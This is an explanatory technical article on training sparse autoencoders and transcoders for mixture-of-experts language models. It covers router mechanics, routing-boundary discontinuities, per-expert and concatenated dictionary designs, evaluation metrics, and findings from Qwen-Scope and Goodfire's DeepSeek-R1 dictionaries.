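# Sparse autoencoders and transcoders for mixture-of-experts language models

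## What are mixture-of-experts layers, sparse autoencoders and transcoders?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model is a neural network that predicts text while running only a small part of itself on each word. It replaces the large networks inside an ordinary language model with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router, a learned component that sends each word to a few of them. This design now dominates among large models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reproduces a ranking from Arena, a website where people vote blind between two models' answers. All seven open models it lists above Google's best open entry are mixtures of experts.

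Sparse autoencoders and transcoders come from interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks compute. Both are dictionaries, meaning learned sets of directions, a few of which are added together at a time to approximate the network's internal activity. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will stand for something a person can name, such as Java code or Polish surnames. For each word, an MoE model selects a few of its many experts, and a dictionary selects a few of its features, which are far more numerous. Most of the direct evidence on whether these two sparse choices are related dates from 2026.

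### The residual stream and the feed-forward layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of d numbers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, this vector passes through a stack of layers with two parts each. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer (often called an MLP) then processes each token separately. Each part computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts of the model. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

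The simplest feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero), and multiplies by another matrix to get back to d numbers. The numbers in the middle are the neurons. Recent models use a gated version, which *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) gives as

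u = W_down (W_up h ⊙ Act(W_gate h))

Here h is the input, Act is the nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A neuron's value is the product of two numbers computed from h, and its column of W_down is the direction it writes into the residual stream.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

An MoE layer places N of these networks side by side. For a token with input h, the router computes one score per expert, and only the k experts with the highest scores run. In current open models the router is a single linear map, s = W_r h + b_r, according to Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. Raising N while holding k fixed adds parameters but almost no computation, as Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mixtral of Experts*. This is why people quote two sizes for an MoE model, its total parameters and the active parameters that a single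 token uses.

A softmax then turns the chosen experts' scores into gating weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by a total, which differs between models. In Mixtral, Jiang and colleagues take the softmax over only the chosen experts, so the weights sum to one. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) takes it over all the experts and does not rescale the chosen weights. Suppose three experts score 2, 1 and 0, and k is 2. The weights are 0.73 and 0.27 under Mixtral's rule, but 0.67 and 0.24 under OLMoE's, which assigns the other 0.09 to the expert that does not run. Under OLMoE's rule, the layer therefore writes a smaller update when the router spreads its scores evenly.

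Finally the layer multiplies each chosen expert's output u_j by its gating weight g_j and adds up the results:

y = Σ_j g_j · u_j, with j running over the chosen experts

This vector y is the layer output, and the model adds it to the residual stream. Only the sum goes on to later layers.

Some models also have a shared expert, which runs on every token regardless of which experts the router chooses. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the mixture-of-experts model in the Gemma 4 family has one. Muennighoff and colleagues tried shared experts and found they did not help.

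| Model | Layers | Experts per layer | Active per token | Shared | Total / active parameters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | none | 47B / 13B | Jiang and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9B / 1.3B | Muennighoff and colleagues; layers from Yoon and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5B / 3.3B | Yoon and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none | 21B / 3.6B | Yoon and colleagues |
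| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 | 25.2B / 3.8B | Google DeepMind |

Experts vary widely in width. Each Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons and writes into a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. An expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B has only 704 neurons, according to *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026), and writes into a stream of 2,816 numbers. Findings about one kind of expert may not apply to the other.

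### Load balancing

Left to itself, a router can settle on a few favourites. Only the experts that run on a token learn from it, so an expert that the router prefers early in training improves faster and attracts still more tokens. Developers counter this with a load-balancing loss, an extra penalty during training. *LD-MoLE* (2025) writes it, with the symbols adapted, as

L_balance = N · Σ_j F_j · P_j

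where F_j is the fraction of tokens that go to expert j and P_j is the average probability that the router gives to j. With 64 experts and one expert per token, an even spread scores 1, and sending every token to the same expert scores 64. Muennighoff and colleagues added this kind of penalty to OLMoE's training objective with a weight of 0.01.

Developers use the balancing loss partly for hardware reasons. They can put different experts on different processors, and Jiang and colleagues warn that an overloaded processor becomes a bottleneck. *OpenMoE* (2024) likewise justifies the loss as a way to improve parallel processing. Too much balancing lowers accuracy, at least when a developer adapts a finished model to new tasks. In *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) raised the weight of the loss from zero to 0.1 on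 three MoE models, and average accuracy on their two target tasks fell from 68.5% to 58.6%.

The formula has no term for meaning, which matters for interpretation. Tokens can be spread evenly whether the experts divide them by subject, by spelling, or in some way that has no name.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons in a feed-forward layer are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated concepts. As a result, collecting the passages on which a neuron is most active and looking for what they share often fails to explain the neuron. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model holds more features than it has dimensions (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *SAE Interprets MoE*), so the features have to overlap.

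A small example shows how this can work. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but suppose a network stores three features there as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength a, the stored vector is a times the first direction. Its dot product with that direction is a, and with each of the other two it is −a/2. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers the feature exactly. If the first two features are both active with strength a, however, the dot product with each of their directions is a/2, so the network still identifies the active features but halves their strengths.

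Features can overlap with little interference as long as few are active at once. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, and features for Java or surnames are absent from most text. A single neuron in a network with overlapping features responds slightly to many of them, so the passages that activate it most strongly look unrelated.

### The sparse autoencoder

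A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It maps a vector of d numbers to m features, with m far larger than d, lets only a few of them be active, and rebuilds the vector from those few. For the layer output y, with the notation of Zhuo and colleagues:

f = TopK_κ(ReLU(W_enc y + b_enc))

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

Row i of the encoder matrix W_enc is the pattern that feature i looks for in y, and the result f_i is the feature's activation. TopK keeps the κ largest activations and sets the others to zero. (The Greek letter distinguishes the number of active features from k, the number of active experts.) Column i of the decoder matrix W_dec is the feature's direction, and the reconstruction ŷ adds up the directions of the active features, each scaled by its activation. Training adjusts the matrices and the constant vectors b to make the squared error small over a large body of text:

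L_SAE = ‖y − ŷ‖²

Without a limit on the number of active features, an SAE with m larger than d could copy its input perfectly without making it easier to interpret. When only 32 or 64 features can describe each token, the SAE reconstructs its inputs best by learning directions that recur across many texts, and these tend to be easier to name than neurons.

Bistras and Johnson credit the method to Cunningham and colleagues and to Gao and colleagues. Earlier dictionaries had no TopK step and were trained with a penalty λ·Σ_i f_i added to the loss, which discourages feature activity but leaves the researcher to find a suitable λ by trial. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) uses TopK, taken from Gao and colleagues, because it sets the number of active features directly. Dictionaries can have over a million features, and Zhuo and colleagues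 gave each of theirs 2²⁰ for one layer.

Researchers also use the same method to train SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of one expert instead of y. The choice of activations determines what information the dictionary receives.

### The transcoder

An SAE describes a vector that the layer has already produced. A transcoder describes the step from the layer's input to its output, and the only change in the formulas is that the encoder reads h instead of y:

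f = TopK_κ(ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc))

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

L_transcoder = ‖y − ŷ‖²

The error term still compares ŷ with the true layer output, so the transcoder has to approximate the layer's computation with a few active features. In an MoE layer that computation includes the routing, but a single transcoder for the whole layer gets no information about which experts ran beyond what it can infer from h.

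Dunefsky and colleagues wanted transcoders in order to trace how a feature in one layer gives rise to a feature in a later one. With SAEs on either side of a feed-forward layer, the path between two features runs through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and an experiment on one input tells the researcher about that input only. A researcher might find that a feature for Polish surnames sets off some later feature in one sentence, and still not know whether English surnames would do the same. With transcoders, the direct contribution of feature i to feature i′ in a later layer, on the same token, is

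f_i · (decoder direction of i · encoder row of i′)

The second factor depends only on trained weights, so it is the same for every input. The same method also gives a feature's direct effect on each word piece in the model's vocabulary. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the word pieces with the strongest direct effect included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski". From these, researchers identified it as a feature for Polish and similar surnames before looking at any passages.

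Transcoders appear to offer this convenience with little loss of interpretability. In a blind test on Pythia-410M, a small research model, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE on the feed-forward layer's input. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features, a difference too small to rank the two methods.

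Recent work includes two variants of the transcoder. Paulo and colleagues add a skip connection, a term W_skip h in the reconstruction, which lets a linear map compute part of the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders, which read the input of one feed-forward layer and are trained jointly to predict contributions to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

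### How researchers score a dictionary

Explained variance measures the reconstruction itself. With ȳ for the average activation and sums over all test tokens,

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a dictionary that always outputs the average. Some papers instead report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 1 minus this score. The score depends on which activations are being reconstructed. Bistras and Johnson compute theirs on the outputs of individual experts, each multiplied by its gating weight, so a value of 0.5 there does not mean the same quality as 0.5 on the residual stream.

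The number of active features per token, often called L0, measures sparsity. In a TopK dictionary, L0 is at most κ. Dictionaries with a higher L0 generally reconstruct better but leave more features to interpret per token, so comparing their explained variance is only fair when their L0 is similar.

A splicing test measures how well the rest of the model works with the reconstruction. The researcher runs the model on ordinary text, replaces y with ŷ at the chosen layer, lets the later layers continue from there, and measures the rise in cross-entropy loss. This loss is higher when the model gives the true next token a lower probability. Dunefsky and colleagues compare the spliced loss with the loss after replacing the layer's output with its average, which gives a worst case. Some papers use the two losses to calculate "loss recovered", the share of the loss increase from removing the layer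 that the dictionary prevents. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, splicing in an SAE raised the loss by 1.60%, compared with 0.53% for a skip transcoder.

To test whether a person can understand a feature, which none of these numbers measures, researchers now mostly rely on automatic labelling by another language model. Paulo and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B forty short passages per feature, drawn evenly from weak to strong activations and with the active tokens highlighted, and had it write an explanation. The same model then used the explanation to judge 50 new passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not. In a detection test, it judges whether a passage activates the feature. In a fuzzing test, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate it. A third score, simulation, compares predicted activation strengths with real ones. Guessing would score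 about 50% on detection, so a score of 70% means the label carries some information but misses a good deal.

A good score on one of these measures does not guarantee a good score on the others. Explained variance weights each part of an activation by its size, but later layers may depend on small parts, and interpretability depends only on whether each feature has a recognisable meaning. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features and 32 active, Paulo and colleagues' plain transcoders scored higher than their SAEs on fuzzing (85.4% against 74.6%) but increased the loss more when spliced into the model (1.23% against 1.10%).

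## Where can a dictionary be trained, and what information is lost at each place?

A researcher can train a dictionary on the activations at any step of an MoE layer, including the input h, the separate expert outputs u_j, and their sum y, in which each u_j is weighted by its gating weight g_j. The choice determines what the researcher can learn from the features and whether they can trace a feature to a particular expert.

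| Dictionary | Input | Target | Does the expert's identity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream SAE | h, or h + y | the same vector | No, though the router's scores follow from h |
| Layer-output SAE | y | y | No, but a researcher can recompute each expert's share |
| Whole-layer transcoder | h | y | Only as far as features can infer the routing from h |
| Per-expert SAE | u_j | u_j | Yes |
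| Per-expert transcoder | h | u_j | Yes |
| Concatenated SAE | all g_j · u_j, end to end | the same vector | Yes |

The entries in the last column follow from the layer's formulas, not from experiments.

### The residual stream

The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts of the model, so a feature that an SAE finds there may come from the nearest MoE layer, a much earlier attention layer, or several parts that each contributed a little. A dictionary trained there can show what information the model holds about a token at a given depth, but not where that information came from.

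A dictionary on h, just before the MoE layer, does have one advantage for studying routing. Because the router is linear, its scores split into one term per feature. If ĥ is the dictionary's reconstruction of h, and no normalisation step intervenes, the score of expert j is

s_j = Σ_i f_i · (w_j · d_i) + constant + w_j · (h − ĥ)

where w_j is the router's row for expert j and d_i is the direction of feature i. Each feature raises or lowers each expert's score by a fixed amount per unit of activation, so a researcher can list the features that pushed a token towards an expert. The list explains the router's choice but not what the expert then does.

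The last term is the reconstruction error, and even a small error can change the routing. The chosen set of experts stays the same if every score moves by less than half the margin, which is the gap between the k-th highest score and the next one. With scores of 2, 1 and 0.9 and k = 2, the margin is 0.1, so lowering the second score by 0.06 and raising the third by 0.06 replaces the second expert with the third. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) proves a stability result of this kind for predicted router states, and concludes that good prediction alone does not determine whether the routing stays the same. By the same reasoning, an SAE with high explained variance on h can still produce reconstructions that send tokens near a tie to the wrong experts.

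### The layer output

An SAE on y describes only what this layer added, so its features no longer mix in the work of earlier layers. The experts' separate contributions disappear in the sum. Suppose a residual stream has two dimensions. On one token, expert A writes (2, 0) and expert B writes (0, 2), each with a gating weight of 0.5. On another token, expert C writes (1, 1) with a weight of 1. (For a router that always picks two experts, let the second token use two experts that both write (1, 1).) The layer outputs are

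0.5 · (2, 0) + 0.5 · (0, 2) = (1, 1)

1 · (1, 1) = (1, 1)

Any function of y gives the same result for both tokens, so an SAE on y will assign them the same features regardless of its training data, dictionary size or loss.

That is the right behaviour if the question is what the layer contributed, because the layer makes the same update for both tokens. The lost information matters to someone asking how the layer arrived at (1, 1).

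A researcher who still has the model can recover part of the lost information afterwards. The encoder is linear in y apart from its constant, so Zhuo and colleagues split each feature's activation exactly into one term per expert, g_j · (encoder row · u_j). With an encoder row of (1, 1) and no constant, for example, the feature's activation is 2 on both tokens, but experts A and B supply 1 each on one token, while expert C supplies all 2 on the other. Computing the split requires the separate expert outputs, which the dictionary can't provide, so the researcher has to rerun the layer.

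Knowing which experts ran would not be enough to recover their separate outputs from the sum y by linear algebra. Bistras and Johnson note that each expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B has 704 neurons, so its output always lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions in the 2,816-dimensional stream. Eight experts together have 5,632 neuron values, but y gives only 2,816 equations, so without h, many combinations of neuron values fit the same y.

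### The whole layer from input to output

A whole-layer transcoder has information that an SAE on y lacks because it reads h. The router and the experts all compute from h, so the tokens in the example, which take different routes, must have different inputs. A transcoder can therefore assign them different features even though their targets are the same.

Its features still carry no expert labels. Zhuo and colleagues' split does not work here either, because the encoder row multiplies h, so the activation contains no sum over experts to split. From a feature like the surname feature Dunefsky and colleagues found, a researcher would learn that surnames lead to a certain update, but not that expert 76 produced it.

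A transcoder can predict a layer's output well without computing it the way the layer does. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared the derivatives of 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with those of the real layers, and found that the agreement came mostly from features that copy a single neuron. In an MoE layer, a neuron contributes only when the router has picked its expert. A feature that copied the neuron would also have to switch off whenever the expert does not run, and one encoder row with one threshold cannot in general check both that the neuron is active and that its expert was picked. How much this hurts a trained transcoder would have to be measured.

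### Jumps at routing boundaries

The router's choice of experts creates a further difficulty that dense layers do not have. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the layer's input space as divided into cells. Within a cell, the same k experts run and the output changes smoothly with h. Crossing into another cell changes the set of experts and therefore the formula the layer computes.

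The number of possible sets of active experts grows quickly with the number of experts. Each layer allows 28 sets in Mixtral, 35,960 in gpt-oss-20b, about 4.4 billion in OLMoE, and about 1.4 trillion in Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which both activate 8 of 128 experts. Ten million training tokens can include at most ten million sets at one layer, fewer than one in 100,000 of those possible in the last two models.

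The count somewhat overstates the problem, because all 1.4 trillion formulas combine the same 128 expert networks. A dictionary that learned the experts and the routing rule would cover every set of experts. But a whole-layer transcoder isn't given the experts or the routing rule, so it has to approximate their combined result with a few dozen active features.

The output also jumps at the border between two cells. Most borders involve only two experts with equal scores. Tran Huu and colleagues prove that the regions near ties among more experts take up a vanishing share of the input space, and that an input drifting at random first leaves its cell through a two-expert tie with probability one. So it is enough to follow one swap. Let a be the weakest chosen expert and b the strongest one left out. On the border both have the score s. Under Mixtral's rule, the weight of a just before the swap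 is

g = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ_j exp(s_j)), with j running over the other k − 1 chosen experts

Just after the swap, b takes the place of a. Since b has the same score, its weight is the same g, and the other experts keep their weights because the total in the denominator has not changed. Under OLMoE's rule, the denominator covers all the experts and does not depend on the swap at all. With either rule, every term cancels except two:

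y_after − y_before = g · (u_b − u_a)

For example, suppose k is 2 and the scores are 2, 1 and 1, so the weaker chosen expert has a weight of 0.27. If the tied experts a and b write (2, 0) and (0, 2), switching from a to b makes the output jump by 0.27 · (−2, 2), or (−0.54, 0.54), however small the change in h. The output doesn't jump if both experts write the same vector.

The formula is derived mathematically and does not show how large the jumps are in real models. The weight g is often modest. For example, Zhuo and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked of the eight experts at layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B had an average weight of 0.074. Tran Huu and colleagues measured a jump directly in a four-layer image model with 32 experts, 4 of them active. As they moved an input closer to the border, the difference between the outputs on the two sides did not shrink to zero. They had picked an input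 with a large jump, so the test confirms that jumps occur but does not show their typical size in a language model.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on how often tokens lie close to a border. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, they ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on the same text in two software systems, one for generating text and one for training. The systems do the same mathematics but round numbers differently. On responses to 2,048 mathematics problems, about 10% of routing decisions differed between the systems, and 94% of tokens had a different set of experts in at least one layer. Some of these differences probably follow from others, because a swap in one layer alters the input to the next router. Even so, rounding noise would not change so many decisions if most tokens had a wide margin.

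The swaps had a small but measurable effect on the model's predictions. Ma and colleagues computed the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the two systems' next-token predictions. It was 0.0015 for the MoE model and 0.0006 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. When they forced the training system to use the experts the other system had chosen, the MoE model's KL divergence fell to 0.00075, so most of the excess over the dense model came from changes in routing. The low average also means that many swaps hardly matter, although tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one.

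### Which transcoders can jump?

A transcoder that uses plain ReLU, like those of Dunefsky and colleagues, computes a continuous function of h. Its prediction therefore approaches the same vector from both sides of a routing border, while the true output approaches a different vector from each side. The prediction must then be wrong by at least half the jump on one side. In the example above, the jump has length 0.76, so the error is at least 0.38 on one side.

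A ReLU transcoder can approximate the jump at the border with a steep ramp. If t is the distance past the border and ε is a small width, ReLU(t/ε) − ReLU(t/ε − 1) is 0 before the border and 1 once t exceeds ε. Two features with opposite decoder directions can produce this function, but both stay active everywhere past the ramp and their activations grow with t/ε, so a penalty on feature activity discourages this solution.

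Dictionaries with JumpReLU or TopK activations can have true jumps. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) show in *SplInterp* that SAEs with ReLU, TopK or JumpReLU are all linear plus a constant within separate regions, but only the ReLU version is continuous where the regions meet. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold τ and otherwise sets it to zero, so when a feature crosses the threshold, the output jumps by τ times the feature's direction. In a TopK dictionary, one feature replaces another when their activations tie at some value v, and the output jumps by v times the difference between their directions. The MoE layer's own jump has the same form, with g in place of v. The result depends only on the activation function, so it also applies to transcoders.

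A JumpReLU feature can jump, but its jumps may not match those of the real output. If its threshold lay exactly where the scores of a and b tie, it would jump everywhere along that boundary, including at inputs where the router picks both experts or neither and the real output is smooth. The real jump also varies along the boundary, because g, u_a and u_b all depend on h, while the feature always jumps by the same vector. A transcoder would therefore need many features to follow one pair of experts closely, and with 128 experts there are 8,128 pairs that could swap. We cannot tell from the algebra whether training finds such features.

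Some researchers remove the jumps from the model. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the router's top-k step with ReLU, so that an expert's weight falls to zero before it drops out. Tran Huu and colleagues keep the top-k router but add experts whose scores lie just below the cutoff, with weights that fade out smoothly. On the WikiText-103 corpus, this lowered perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 35.52 to 34.35 in a model that used an average of 2.5 experts per token instead of 2. A ReLU transcoder would have no jumps to reproduce in such a layer. This does not help with models already in use, because smoothing a trained model changes the function that the researcher set out to explain.

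### One dictionary for each expert

A per-expert SAE reconstructs the output of one expert before the layer adds the outputs together. In the two-route example, the dictionaries of A and B run on one token and the dictionary of C runs on the other, so this design keeps the routes separate. An intermediate design applies one shared dictionary to the separate expert outputs. It receives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) as three different vectors, which is enough to separate the routes, but it does not receive labels showing which expert produced each vector.

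Bistras and Johnson trained both the SAE and the transcoder form of the per-expert design on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Each expert's encoder receives an input without its gating weight, and the weight enters only in the loss, which up to a fixed scale is

L = Σ_j ‖g_j · (u_j − û_j)‖²

Errors on an expert that barely contributes therefore count for little. The expert's label also provides information before any training starts, because it identifies the subspace the expert writes into and so narrows down the possible outputs. This may explain part of any advantage over a shared dictionary, but Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much.

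The loss does not measure the error of the layer output, which is the length of the sum Σ_j g_j · (u_j − û_j). The experts' errors can reinforce or cancel one another in this sum, so with eight experts its squared length can be anything from zero to eight times L. Bistras and Johnson report only the error on the separate outputs, so the quality of the recombined layer output is unknown. Their comparison also does not include a single SAE on the summed output, so their results do not show whether the per-expert design is better or worse than that.

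Per-expert dictionaries also handle some kinds of feature badly. If two experts jointly produce a direction that neither writes alone, each expert's dictionary captures only part of it. If two experts write opposite vectors that cancel, their dictionaries show two active features even though the vectors add nothing to the layer's output. If several experts write the same concept, each dictionary has to learn it separately. Bistras and Johnson acknowledge the risk of duplicates but did not count them.

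A per-expert SAE describes an expert's output, while a per-expert transcoder describes how the expert computes that output from h. All the transcoders at a layer read the same h, and each predicts its own expert's output. That output is a continuous function of h, so even a ReLU transcoder doesn't have to model routing jumps. When the router replaces expert a with expert b, the recombined prediction switches from a's transcoder to b's and changes by g · (û_b − û_a) at the routing boundary. Any error in this jump comes only from the errors of the two transcoders.

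The transcoders take the chosen experts and their weights from the model's own router, so they don't explain the routing, and someone tracing a behaviour needs a separate account of it. Tracing also becomes slightly more complicated, because a feature's direct effect on a later feature now includes the factor g_j, which changes from token to token. The effect still includes a factor that depends only on trained weights, but that factor applies only to tokens on which both features' experts run.

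### Attention heads as a precedent

Interpretability researchers faced a similar choice with attention layers, where several heads in parallel each produce a short vector and one linear map combines these vectors. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE per layer on the heads' concatenated vectors, before the linear map. They chose this over a separate SAE for each head because several heads may produce a feature together.

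Concatenating the heads' vectors keeps each head's contribution visible. A feature's direction then consists of one slice per head, and Kissane and colleagues measure a head's share in writing the feature as the norm of its slice divided by the sum of the norms of all the slices. They can also split a feature's activation on a given token into one term per head. They sampled 30 random features from each layer of GPT-2 small and judged 80% interpretable on average. Using the same method, they examined all 144 heads in the model and estimate that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

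The equivalent for an MoE layer is a vector with one block per expert, holding g_j · u_j for each chosen expert and zeros for the others. The tokens of the two-route example become (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), so a dictionary can tell them apart. One feature can also span A and B, which is impossible with separate dictionaries. The other designs are restricted versions of this one. If each feature may have only one non-zero slice, the dictionary becomes a set of per-expert SAEs, except for how they select active features. If every slice of an encoder row must be the same vector w, the encoder computes Σ_j w · (g_j u_j) = w · y, as in a layer-output SAE.

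Concatenating the outputs of all experts requires a much larger dictionary than concatenating those of attention heads. The heads' vectors together have at most as many numbers as the residual stream vector. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the outputs of the 128 experts, at 2,816 numbers each, make a vector of 360,448 numbers, of which at most 22,528 are non-zero on any token. A dictionary with 65,536 features, the number Bistras and Johnson used, would need about 23.6 billion parameters for its directions alone, nearly as many as the whole model has. Their per-expert dictionaries need about 185 million. Using the experts' neuron values instead of their outputs is closer to what Kissane and colleagues did, and reduces the 23.6 billion to 5.9 billion.

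Every attention head also runs on every token, but only 8 of the 128 experts run on any given token. A feature that spans experts A and B fits poorly on tokens where the router picks A without B, because its direction then writes into B's block, which should be zero. The dictionary would need extra features for those tokens, or a rule that ignores the blocks of experts that did not run.

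## What have residual-stream dictionaries found in mixture-of-experts models?

An SAE on the residual stream needs no information about experts or routers, so researchers can train one on an MoE model with code they wrote for dense models. Perhaps for this reason, the main public collection for MoE models, *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers only the residual stream. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares five open collections, of which only Qwen-Scope includes MoE models. The collections for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 also include SAEs on attention and feed-forward outputs, as well as transcoders.

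### Qwen-Scope

Deng and colleagues, who work on the Qwen models at Alibaba, trained SAEs on every layer of seven Qwen models. Two are mixtures of experts, and they account for 176 of the 544 SAEs.

| Model | Type | Layers | Residual stream size | Features per dictionary (active per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | dense | 28 | 2,048 | 32K (50), 32K (100) |
| Qwen3-8B | dense | 36 | 4,096 | 64K (50), 64K (100) |
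| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 48 | 2,048 | 32K (50), 128K (100) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | dense | 24 | 2,048 | 32K (50), 32K (100) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | dense | 32 | 4,096 | 64K (50), 64K (100) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | dense | 64 | 5,120 | 80K (50), 80K (100) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 40 | 2,048 | 32K (50), 128K (100) |

All the dictionaries use TopK. The training text came from Qwen's private pretraining data, so outsiders cannot repeat the training exactly. Deng and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to reduce the number of dead features (features that never activate), and report that almost all the dictionaries had a negligible number of them. They also discarded activations with extremely large norms, which occurred most often at the first token in two of the dense models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B.

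*Qwen-Scope* reports no explained variance for any dictionary, dense or MoE, so it does not show whether an MoE model's residual stream is harder to reconstruct than a dense model's. The released files would allow a reasonable test. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B have residual streams of the same size and dictionaries of the same design, with 32K features and 50 active. Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B form a similar pair. The models in each pair also differ in capability, but a large gap in explained variance would still be informative. The wider MoE dictionaries are less useful for this comparison because they have four times as many features as any dictionary for the dense model in the pair.

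Anyone who runs this test must decide how to handle very long activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluated six Qwen-Scope dictionaries, all for the dense Qwen3-8B, and notes that Deng and colleagues did not specify their cutoff for long activations. The cutoff can change the result greatly. Suppose 1,000 tokens each contribute 1 unit of variance and one token contributes 10,000. A dictionary that reproduces the long activation perfectly but only half the variance of the others leaves 500 of the 11,000 units unexplained, so its explained variance is about 95%. Without the long activation, it is 50%.

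### Do the dictionaries work as tools on MoE models?

Most of *Qwen-Scope* concerns practical uses of the features, and Deng and colleagues demonstrated most of these uses on dense models. To detect toxic text, they picked the few features that activate much more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flagged any text that activates one of them. On English text, this gave an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) above 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. They also used features of Qwen3-8B to find gaps in its safety training data. Accuracy at refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was 77.75% when half of the 8,000 safety examples targeted those gaps, and 71.75% when all of them came from an existing dataset.

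The only experiment with a named MoE model concerns endless repetition, in which a model gets stuck in a loop. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects this because the fault seldom occurs in the responses the model produces during training. To find related features, Deng and colleagues compared each feature's activation at the first and last occurrences of a repeated token and kept those whose activation rose most. In Qwen3-8B, adding these features' directions to the residual stream made normal responses repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition. The features were also active when the model copied out a question on request, so penalising them directly could have damaged a useful ability.

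Deng and colleagues instead used the features to generate bad examples. For each training question, the model wrote one response with the repetition features amplified and the other responses normally, and the reinforcement learning algorithm penalised the repetition. In Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of endlessly repetitive responses fell faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

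The effects on general ability were also similar across the two architectures. After reinforcement learning, accuracy on MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test, rose by 5.6 points in Qwen3-1.7B, 2.3 in Qwen3-8B and 5.8 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The MoE model's scores on the other five tests rose or fell by about a point or less. Residual-stream features can therefore steer an MoE model strongly enough to be useful in training, at least for this behaviour.

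Steering an MoE model by adding a feature's direction to h also shifts the router's scores, so a strong enough push can change which experts run. If the lowest-scoring chosen expert leads the next one by 0.1, and steering closes that gap by 0.02 per unit of strength, the two swap places once the strength exceeds 5. Part of the change in the model's behaviour may then come from running different experts. Deng and colleagues did not measure how often steering changed the routing.

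### DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b

The largest MoE model with public residual-stream dictionaries may be DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and writes out its reasoning before answering. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained two SAEs on it, one using a custom collection of reasoning problems and the other using OpenR1-Math, a dataset of mathematical reasoning (*Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire, 2025). Both appear to be for layer 37, judging by the release name, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Goodfire gives no dictionary sizes or reconstruction scores, so the only evidence of the SAEs' quality is selected features and steering examples.

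One selected feature responds when the model backtracks in its reasoning. Goodfire could change the operation in the question "What is 1024 times 2?" by amplifying a feature for division, and shorten the model's reasoning by amplifying a feature for answering quickly. Steering had no effect until R1 had written a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats the opening as part of the prompt.

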